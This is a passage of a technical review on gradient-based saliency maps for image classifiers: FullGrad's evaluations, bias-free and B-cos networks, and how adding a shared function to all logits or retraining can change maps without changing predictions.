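One NeurIPS reviewer found these results striking but worried that the processing, which discards signs and magnitudes, might make FullGrad unreliable about which pixels count for or against a class. The reviewer said that guided backpropagation had harmed some fields of biology and medicine by highlighting false positives, and did not want FullGrad to do the same.

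Keeping the signs also causes a problem, which the reviewer showed with the function y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). While the unit is active, raising x raises y, and raising b lowers it. If b is positive, its contribution is negative, and drawing that contribution at the position of x would wrongly suggest that x counts against the class.

At the reviewer's request, Srinivas and Fleuret added a test on MNIST that tries to turn an 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that favour the 8. They also added one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels from the digits. They tried FullGrad with and without absolute values. Unlike the FullGrad they used on photographs, neither version rescales the maps. The first column of numbers gives the shift in log-odds from 8 to 3, where higher is better. The other columns give the fractional change in output after removing 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, where lower is better.

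| Map | 8 to 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Input-gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Without absolute values, FullGrad ranks first at turning an 8 into a 3. With them, it does worse than the plain gradient and beats only the random map. For pixel removal, the version with absolute values does better. Both versions use the same decomposition, so the difference comes only from the processing. The differences in the first column are small compared with the spreads, which are between 18 and 21 for every method except the random map, so the ranking may well vary from one digit to the next.

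Integrated gradients do best at pixel removal because MNIST images are mostly black, which has little to do with the network. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero, so the lowest-scoring 50% or 70% of pixels are usually black already, and replacing them with black changes nothing. The same would happen on a network with random weights. The method has to choose among the digit's pixels only when 90% of all pixels are removed, and there its lead over FullGrad (0.44 against 0.55) is small compared with the spreads of about 0.3. Srinivas and Fleuret also suspect that black-and-white images suit integrated gradients.

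On photographs, the signed version did worse than the standard one in both pixel removal and ROAR. Leaving out only the rescaling helped on MNIST but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose the processing based on the evaluation that matters most for their application, and they expect the standard version to be good enough for most work with images. The reviewer raised the paper's score to 7 on the understanding that Srinivas and Fleuret would be open about these choices, and the published paper has a section on them.

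If we follow this advice and choose the processing because it does well on a test, a good score on that test is no longer independent evidence for the map. We would need a second test, or at least images that we did not use when choosing. As the digits show, a different version may do better on the second test.

### Does the picture depend on the class and the weights?

A third reviewer asked whether FullGrad passes the weight-randomization test in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret published no experiment in which they randomized the weights and examined the resulting saliency map.

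Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, ran this test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They randomized the layers from the top down and compared HOG features of the maps. FullGrad was considerably insensitive to the randomization. They attribute this to the absolute values and expect summing over all layers to make it worse.

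This could happen because the derivative at an inactive ReLU is zero, so only active units contribute to the picture. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 60 are active at one position and 20 at another, and the layers above are random, so that each active unit has a derivative of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The signed derivatives sum to zero on average at both positions, but their absolute values sum to 60 and 20, whatever the random weights are. The picture then mostly reflects how many units are active, which depends on the image and the lower layers. Those layers still have their trained weights in the early steps of the test.

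Khakzar and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on the class. They computed maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with labelled objects, and correlated the HOG features of the two maps. They also used the pointing game, in which a map counts as a hit if its highest value lies on an object of the class being tested. They ran it twice on images containing several classes of object, once with a separate map for each class and once with the top class's map for all of them. If the maps depend on the class, the score should be much lower when the top class's map is used for every class.

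| Map | Correlation between classes | Hits with each class's own map (%) | Hits with the top class's map (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| Input-gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |

Using the map for the correct class adds 25 percentage points for Grad-CAM but only 8 for FullGrad. FullGrad still does much better than guided backpropagation, which fails almost completely, and its correlation is only slightly higher than the plain gradient's.

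To isolate the effect of absolute values, Khakzar and colleagues inserted them into Grad-CAM, before the sum over channels. The correlation between maps for different classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69, and to 0.92 when they also summed over all the layers. This is strong evidence that absolute values can greatly weaken a map's dependence on the class. The effect on FullGrad is probably smaller, though, because Grad-CAM multiplies by the activations, which are the same for every class. When they summed absolute gradients over all the layers without activations, which is closer to what FullGrad does, the correlation was 0.36.

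*There and Back Again* (2020) finds that sensitivity to the class increases with depth, so adding the early layers dilutes what the late ones contribute. It also finds that a weighted combination of layers can do better in the pointing game than any single layer, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The benefit depends on the weights, however, and FullGrad sets these by the number of channels. For comparison, the paper reports a baseline hit rate on PASCAL VOC of 69.6% overall and 42.4% on the difficult images, obtained by always pointing at the centre of the image.

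### Later comparisons

People seem to have trouble telling FullGrad's maps for different classes apart. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph of an animal with a map for each of the network's top four classes, and asked them to pick the map for the true class. They picked correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7% with the input-gradient and 23.7% with FullGrad. Guessing would give 25%. The network was a VGG-16 with 96.6% accuracy, so it could tell the animals apart. The participants may have failed partly because they did not know which features the network uses.

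In another part of the study, participants saw maps for five photographs of the same kind of bird and rated how much the maps focused on similar parts. FullGrad scored highest with 4.51 out of 5, the next method scored 3.92, and Grad-CAM came last with 3.22. Samuel and colleagues count this consistency as a strength. But a map that outlined the bird whatever the class would also get a high rating, and the first experiment's result makes that explanation plausible. FullGrad also came second of nine when participants judged whether the maps justified the network's mistakes, but the averages all lay between 3.11 and 3.38, so this ranking means little.

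*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. It used evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence for each class and derive a degree of belief from it. The researchers removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and took the difference between the average drops in belief, where a larger difference is better.

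| Data set | FullGrad | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Brain MRI scans | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

FullGrad leads on four of the five data sets but does far worse on the brain scans, where its results also vary widely. Over all five data sets, Jeong and colleagues report an average of 0.44 for FullGrad and 0.33 for each of the others. These averages match their table only without the brain scans. With the scans included, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.38, 0.40 and 0.38.

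When FullGrad does best on photographs, it is because it identifies unimportant pixels well. On Imagenette, removing its lowest-scoring pixels first lowered the belief by 0.16, compared with 0.48 for integrated gradients. Removing its highest-scoring pixels first lowered the belief by 0.68, slightly less than the 0.71 for integrated gradients. CIFAR-10 and SVHN show the same pattern, which would be expected if smooth maps benefit from leaving fewer artificial edges. Grad-CAM is also smooth and would have been a good control, but the comparison does not include it.

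It is also somewhat unclear which method Jeong and colleagues tested. They describe computing the maps the way Grad-CAM does, but add that their method also uses bias gradients from the whole network.

Some recent comparisons omit FullGrad. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tested ten other methods on four networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 14.73 and integrated gradients had 18.45 (lower is better). The best score, 11.41, came from a method that integrates gradients over several layers. That method does not rely on a decomposition into bias parts, so its result fits Grabska-Barwińska's view that the benefit comes from combining layers.

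Rankings of this kind can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Elisha and colleagues replaced them with black and saw the same trends with blurring and noise. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which studied breast MRI scans, found that the ranking of methods changed with the replacement. Masking the attention to a region, which leaves the image intact, separated the methods more clearly. This requires a network with attention, so it can't be used on the convolutional networks for which Srinivas and Fleuret designed FullGrad.

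*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that medical users report FullGrad's post-processing, compare FullGrad with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on the same model, and check that the maps are stable across hospitals. It also lists completeness among FullGrad's strengths, but that property holds for the full-gradients, not for the picture a pathologist would see.

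## Networks without bias terms

Full-gradients account for the constant b by adding terms to the explanation. The alternative is to build a network without this constant, so the gradient fully determines the output within each linear region. Whether this is practical depends on how much a classifier needs its biases.

### How much the biases contribute

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes trained networks with biases on three sets of small images and split each logit into w·x and b. They classified the test images with only one of the two parts. For comparison, they trained networks without biases. The table gives accuracy in percent.

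| Data set | Trained with biases, full output | Same network, only w·x | Same network, only b | Trained without biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

Using b alone gives 36.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing among the hundred classes would give 1%. The bias parameters are the same for every image, but b changes with the pattern of active units, so this accuracy shows that the pattern carries information about the class. It does not show that the bias parameters themselves store what the classes look like.

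It also does not show that a classifier needs biases. Removing b from the trained CIFAR-100 network lowers accuracy by 26.5 points, but training without biases lowers it by only 4.

Grabska-Barwińska found a similar contrast in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers. Setting all their biases to zero ruined most of them, except for six networks without batch normalization, including AlexNet and VGG-16. All but one of these six lost less than one percentage point. Their new logits were close to the old ones multiplied by a factor below 1, so the networks became less confident but the ranking of the classes hardly changed. Grabska-Barwińska also trained a ResNet-50, which depends on its biases, to work without them. She shrank the biases step by step while training the network to reproduce its original outputs, and it kept more than 99% of its performance.

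For the choice between two classes, only the difference between their logits matters. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, therefore measured how much of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes comes from the biases:

(b₁ − b₂) / (f₁ − f₂)

If the logits are 5 and 3, for example, and the biases contribute 2.5 and 1 to them, the ratio is 0.75. Böhle and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with different normalization layers. With batch normalization, or with instance normalization, which standardizes each channel within a single image, the biases made up most of the gap. With layer normalization they mattered little. With position normalization, which standardizes across the channels at each position, they tended to favour the runner-up. A map that leaves out b could thus miss most of the reason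 for a prediction in one network and very little in another with nearly the same design. (The networks were of the B-cos type described below, so the ratios may differ in ordinary ReLU networks.)

### Two maps become one

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, use this property to prove that gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Write fᵢ for the derivative of f with respect to input i. The proof is short:

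1. For every α > 0, f(αx) = α f(x).
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α fᵢ(αx) = α fᵢ(x), so fᵢ(αx) = fᵢ(x).
3. The integrated gradients score is xᵢ · ∫₀¹ fᵢ(αx) dα. The derivative is constant along the path, so the score is xᵢ · fᵢ(x).

The same result follows from the geometry. Without biases, every border between linear regions passes through the origin, so the regions are cones. The straight line from the origin to an image therefore stays inside one cone.

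Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases and compared the two maps for each version. They computed integrated gradients numerically, so small differences remain even without biases.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between the maps with biases | Difference without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
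| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. That is fair for VGG16, but ResNet-50 makes about a fifth more mistakes, with its error rate rising from 7.44% to 8.88%.

The gain is mainly in speed, since integrated gradients needed about 128 gradient computations per image to converge and gradient times input needs one. To compare map quality, the researchers blurred the least important pixels of each image first and measured how high the logit stayed. On the AlexNet without biases, both methods scored 7.38, compared with 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for random scores. The plain gradient did slightly better than both on one of the other three tests.

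### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

The impossibility proof relies on each region having one more parameter than the map has scores, and removing the biases removes that extra parameter. Without biases, the dot product of the gradient and the input equals the output. The gradient is also constant within each region, so it satisfies both completeness and weak dependence.

Take the bias-free network from earlier, f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). All three points below lie in one region.

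| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (3, 1) | 6 | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (4, 1) | 7 | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |

Only the gradient has weak dependence. Gradient times input, which is also the integrated gradients map, ranks x₂ first at (2, 1) and x₁ first at (4, 1). Removing the biases also does not reduce the effect of multiplying by the image.

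But two real images rarely share a region. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, searched MNIST and CIFAR-10 for pairs of images with the same prediction and the same active units. They easily found such pairs for networks with 30 units and an accuracy of around 30%. They found a few at about 80% accuracy and none above 90%. In an accurate network, then, weak dependence on the input is mostly limited to small changes to one image and, if the network has no biases, changes in its contrast.

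### What the network can no longer compute

If multiplying an image by a positive constant multiplies every logit by that constant, the predicted class stays the same because the highest logit remains the highest. The probabilities do change. For example, if halving the pixel values turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of the top class falls from 0.67 to 0.51. An input of all zeros gives every class a logit of zero and therefore equal probability.

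How these limits affect images depends on which colour zero represents. If zero is black, the network assigns a plain grey card and a plain white one to the same class, because one image is a multiple of the other, and it gives all classes equal scores for a black image. Many classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training images. Zero then represents a uniform image of that colour, and multiplying the input changes the image's contrast around it.

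Geng and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a network should still recognize a dog in a low-contrast photograph. They tested networks on images multiplied by smaller and smaller numbers, without training the networks on such images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | × 1 | × 0.25 | × 0.1 | × 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with biases | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 3.39 |
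| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, without | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with biases | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, without | 67.33 | 67.33 | 67.33 | 67.33 |

Networks with biases can learn much of this robustness to darkening from examples. When Geng and colleagues added darkened images to the training data, networks with biases did about as well as those without for darkening factors from 0.25 to 0.01, and did worse only at 0.001 and below. Removing biases therefore does little harm when classifying photographs of objects, and may help. But a network without biases would fail at a task in which overall brightness decides the class.

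Geng and colleagues also call equal class scores for the zero image a form of fairness, and hope that this property could help against gender and racial bias. This seems far-fetched, because the property concerns a single blank input and doesn't constrain how the network treats photographs of people. The property is more useful for integrated gradients, whose baseline should have an output near zero. The zero image meets this condition exactly in a network without biases, but often doesn't in popular classifiers with biases. Geng and colleagues found that a vision transformer scored certain classes much higher than others when given the zero image.

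Estimates of the loss in accuracy vary more than these results suggest. Böhle and colleagues compared their own networks with eleven published ImageNet classifiers and with versions of the same classifiers trained without biases. Their figures imply that removing the biases lowered accuracy by between 0.8 points, for VGG-11, and 7.3 points, for ResNet-101. The deeper ResNet-152 lost only 4.9 points, so some of the larger losses may come from difficulties in training rather than limits on what the networks can represent. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking the effect on one's own model first.

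Grabska-Barwińska compared saliency maps from the original ResNet-50 and its bias-free version, multiplying activations by their gradients at every layer. In the original, large parts of these maps switched from positive to negative between layers. In the bias-free version, the scores at every layer added up to the logit, which was 20.2 for the photograph of a gazelle, and the signed maps of most layers became more accurate. But the best maps, which came from the top two layers, did not improve, and neither did the map for the input pixels. In VGG-16, setting the biases to zero hardly changed the maps.

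### B-cos networks

Böhle and colleagues remove the biases and also change what each unit computes, so that its weights come to resemble the patterns it detects. An ordinary unit computes w·x. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length 1, giving ŵ, and then computes

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, it responds less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. For x = (3, 4) and B = 2:

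- Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as x, so the output is 5 · 1 = 5.
- Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with x, so the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8.

The output cannot exceed the length of x, which is 5 here, and reaches it only when the weights and input are aligned. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. This effect is moderate at B = 2, the value used in most of the networks, because a unit still produces 36% of its maximum output when the cosine between its weights and input is 0.6.

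For a given input a, a layer of such units multiplies a by a matrix W̃(a), in which each row of weights is scaled by its own cosine factor. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix that reproduces the logits exactly:

f(x) = W(x) x

Multiplying the row of W(x) for a class by the input, entry by entry, gives a map whose scores add up to that class's logit. To keep the sum exact, Böhle and colleagues remove the learned shift from the normalization layers and the stored mean from batch normalization. In transformers, they treat the attention weights as part of W(x), but the scores don't quite add up to the logit because transformers also add a learned code for each patch's position.

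The table compares the accuracy of B-cos networks on ImageNet with that of the conventional versions, in percent.

| Network | B-cos | Conventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| ViT-Ti, a tiny transformer | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| ViT-L, a large transformer | 75.1 | 75.8 |

Most of the convolutional networks lose less than two points, but ConvNeXt and the small transformers lose much more. Böhle and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt loses more because its designers tuned the training procedure to the original network.

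B-cos maps depend on the class, unlike the maps of guided backpropagation. Böhle and colleagues put nine images of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell on the right image. A uniform map would get 11%. On the B-cos ResNet-50, B-cos maps reached 90.2% and integrated gradients about 57%. On the conventional ResNet-50, integrated gradients reached about 27%. The test does not measure whether the scores mark the right pixels within each image.

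### W(x) is not the gradient

In a ReLU network, W(x) is the gradient and stays constant within a linear region. In a B-cos network with B above 1, the cosine factors change whenever the input's direction changes, so W(x) changes too. For the unit with weights (1, 0), W(x) is (0.6, 0) at (3, 4) and (0.8, 0) at (4, 3). The B-cos network gains completeness this way, but its W(x) does not have weak dependence.

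W(x) also does not measure sensitivity. The true gradient of this unit at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288). Raising x₂ lowers the output, because it turns the input away from the weights, yet W(x) gives x₂ a score of zero. The cosine does not change when the whole input grows, so the unit has the scaling property, and gradient times input is complete as well. The result is two different maps for the same unit:

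- W(x) times the input gives (1.8, 0).
- Gradient times input gives about (2.95, −1.15).

Both add up to 1.8, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them. We can compute W(x) with a backward pass that treats the cosine factors as constants, much as Mehri and colleagues treat the attention weights in their transformers. This is therefore a form of modified backpropagation, but Böhle and colleagues designed the network to suit it.

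The output of almost any network can be written as W(x) x, for example with W(x) = f(x) xᵀ/‖x‖², which is a rescaled copy of the image. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that work on graphs, acknowledges that exactness alone is not enough and argues that the decomposition is meaningful in B-cos networks because their weights are aligned with the input, which is not generally true of ReLU networks. That is a reasonable argument for maps that people can read, but the alignment does not show how the output would change if a pixel changed.

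### Biases that come back through the image

Böhle and colleagues store each pixel as six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can contribute to a logit. This encoding also removes most of the drawback described above, because a black image is no longer an input of zeros and darkening a photograph no longer multiplies the whole input by a constant.

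A network without bias terms can still rebuild a bias if its input encodes each colour value r as both r and 1 − r. If a linear unit gives both the weight c, their contributions add up to c whatever the colour. In a B-cos network with B = 2, the cosine factor changes this amount. The map's sum over the pixels still equals the logit, but the constant appears in the map as if it were evidence from the image.

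Böhle and colleagues observed something similar in some of their networks, which used the edges of the image to add a large positive amount to the logits of all classes and used features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong ones. The maps were complete, but they highlighted the border of every photograph. Subtracting the average map over all classes made them highlight the object again, because a constant shared by all classes cancels. When the researchers changed the training targets so that the logits of the wrong classes no longer had to be strongly negative, the maps focused on the object. So a network without bias parameters can still have something that works like a bias, and a user might well mistake it for evidence.

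### Converting pretrained networks

Training a large B-cos network from scratch is expensive. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from an existing classifier instead. They first rewrite it as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, which leaves its outputs unchanged. To move from three colour channels to six, they use the fact that subtracting the average colour turns the extra channels into the negatives of the first three. If s is a colour value after this step and w its weight, then

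(w/2) · s + (−w/2) · (−s) = w · s

They then raise B to 2, remove the biases and continue training. The converted networks keep their ReLUs and do not scale their weights to length 1. Converting a DenseNet-121 was 4.7 times as fast as training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy, and converting a small vision transformer was 9 times as fast. After one pass through the training data, the maps already resembled those of ordinary B-cos networks. The method also worked on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text.

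In this version, the two channels for a colour always add up to zero, so a linear unit can no longer combine them into a constant. This removes one source of hidden biases. It also means that, at least in convolutional networks whose other layers have the scaling property, changing the contrast around the average colour once again cannot change the predicted class.

Before the extra training, the converted network computes the same function as the original, and its maps are hard to read. The maps become clear only once the function has changed, so they explain the retrained network, which may not share the original's faults. For example, a wolf classifier might start or stop relying on snow after the extra training.

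More recent work applies the same idea to other models. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) builds image generators without biases, so that W(x) summarizes the whole computation. *FaCT* (2025) explains classifiers in terms of concepts instead of pixels. It combines a B-cos network with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large set. Their encoders also have no biases, so the concepts' contributions can reproduce the logits.

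## Maps that change while the class probabilities stay the same

The B-cos maps that highlighted the border of every photograph are one case of a general problem. An amount that all the logits share cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't affect the class probabilities, but it still appears in any map of a single logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that the gradient of one logit is meaningless on its own. Srinivas and Fleuret list their own full-gradient paper among the works affected.

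### Adding one function to every logit

Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit f_c changes from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a logit can take any form without changing any prediction.

Take a classifier with three inputs and two classes, whose logits are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂, and let g = 10x₃. At the input (2, 1, 1) we get:

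| | Before adding g | After adding g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | 2 and 1 | 12 and 11 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of f₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| Gradient of f₁ times input | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 10) |
| Gradient of f₁ − f₂ | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

After the change, x₃ has by far the largest score, although it has no influence on the choice between the classes.

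Full-gradients of a logit must change when g is added to every logit, because their parts add up to the logit. In the example, the input part rises from 2 to 12. Adding 100 to the last bias of every class similarly adds 100 to the bias part. Subtracting the full-gradients of one logit from those of another removes g, because g has the same derivatives in both.

All these maps describe the logit correctly, but the probabilities do not determine the logit. Implementation invariance is the condition that networks computing the same function get the same map. The input-gradient meets this condition only if "function" means the logits. The two classifiers in the table give the same probabilities for every input but get different maps. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that integrated gradients should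 use probabilities.

A test that removes pixels can also mislead if it measures the change in a logit. Setting x₃ to zero lowers the first logit from 12 to 2, which seems to confirm the map, but the probability stays at 0.73. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

### Altered networks

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas tested such a shift on VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the derivative of the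 loss with respect to the added amount is zero.

The evidence consists of a few pictures, and the peak in the corner is hard to explain with the standard Grad-CAM formula. That formula averages each channel's derivatives over all positions, so the alteration should raise the weights of all channels equally, which favours the places with the strongest activations. A peak in the corner would make sense if the software instead multiplied derivatives and activations position by position. With either calculation, the alteration adds the same pattern to the maps of all classes.

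*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) instead changed the weights of existing networks. The researchers continued training three ImageNet classifiers, adding a penalty on the saliency map to the usual classification loss. One version of the penalty was lower when the Grad-CAM map highlighted the frame of the picture, whatever the picture showed. The table gives the results on 10,000 images held out from training. A success is a map that came close to the intended frame.

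| Network | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Another penalty swapped the maps for two classes in pictures that combined elephants and fire engines. With LRP, this worked for about 95% of the test pictures on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and redirecting its maps on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

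Since the accuracy changed slightly, the new maps might have been correct maps of networks that now relied on different pixels. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to give low Grad-CAM scores to the pixels that had originally scored highest. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original map, the manipulated network's predictions worsened almost exactly as much as the original network's. Removing pixels in the order given by the new map did less damage than removing them at random. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same pixels, although its own map no longer highlighted them. Grad-CAM passes the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a developer can conceal what a network uses even when the saliency method passes those tests.

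Srinivas and Fleuret offer the shift as an analytical explanation for such results, but it is probably not the only one. Heo and colleagues point out that two decision boundaries can classify the same test images almost equally well yet have very different gradients. Such a difference also affects the gradients of probabilities. In an example from Srinivas and Fleuret, adding ε sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε but changes its derivative by up to εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10.

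*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) also shows, in theory and by experiment, that saliency maps can be manipulated. It proposes a defence that keeps only the part of a map that points in directions in which real images vary. Finding those directions takes a lot of computation for large photographs such as ImageNet's.

### Why ordinary gradients still look meaningful

If the gradient of a logit can be anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks it often marks the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that starts from a second way of reading the logits. Define a joint density of images and classes as

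p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax formula for the probability of a class given the image. If all classes are equally common, f_c(x) is also, up to a constant, the logarithm of the density of images within class c. Its gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class according to this density.

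The gradient of a logit then has two parts:

∇f_c = ∇log p_c + Σ_k p_k ∇f_k

The first part concerns the choice between classes. The second is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the density of the image regardless of class. Adding g changes which images count as typical, but not how the network classifies them. In the example above, the first part stays at (0.27, −0.27, 0), while the second changes from (0.73, 0.27, 0) to (0.73, 0.27, 10).

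Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 in ways meant to improve or worsen the resemblance. Score-matching improves it by minimizing the average over real images of

trace(∇²f_c) + ½‖∇f_c‖²

This favours logits that are nearly flat at a real image and decrease around it. The trace takes a lot of computation, so the researchers estimated it from how much the logit changed when they added a little noise to the image. "Anti-score-matching" instead raises the trace, up to a limit. The researchers trained a fourth network with only a penalty on the size of the gradient.

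To judge the implicit densities, they generated images by gradient ascent on a logit, starting from random inputs. The sample score is the percentage of these images that a separately trained classifier labeled correctly.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Sample score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score-matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

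The gradient maps followed the same broad pattern. Maps from the score-matched network and the network with the gradient penalty looked clearest, and maps from the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring pixels, accuracy also fell least for the first two networks and most for the anti-score-matched one.

These results are good evidence that training can change how meaningful gradients look without improving the classifier, since all three altered networks were less accurate than the ordinary one. They are weaker evidence that the density is the cause. The gradient penalty is not designed to change the density, yet it gave better samples than score-matching did. Both methods keep gradients small, and that alone might explain the clearer maps. Score-matching was also unreliable. Across 20 settings, its sample score ranged from 0.97% to 85.64%,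 and seven settings did worse than ordinary training.

The explanation for ordinary networks is still a conjecture. Srinivas and Fleuret do not know why normal training would produce a realistic density, though they suggest that it may implicitly penalize large gradients. One of their measurements counts against the explanation, because the ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones.

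They also used the gradients of all four networks to decide which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input images. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks did better than the ordinary network's own, even though a map from another network cannot depend on the weights of the network it is supposed to explain. The test therefore seems to measure how well a map locates the informative parts of a photograph, more than how well it shows what the network does with them.

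### Comparing one class with the others

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. The obvious replacement is the gradient of the probability, which Lerma and Lucas write as

∇p_c = p_c (∇f_c − Σ_k p_k ∇f_k)

The probabilities add up to 1, so a ∇g common to all the logits cancels. A second option is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which requires choosing a class to compare with.

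Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, connect the two. Comparing a class with the average of all the others can hide a feature that separates it from only one of them, while comparing it with the strongest rival ignores the rest. They propose a weighted contrast,

∇f_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s ∇f_s, where α_s = exp(f_s) / Σ_{k≠c} exp(f_k)

so likelier rivals count for more. Since α_s = p_s / (1 − p_c), the gradient of the probability is exactly p_c(1 − p_c) times this contrast. The two maps have the same pattern and differ only in scale.

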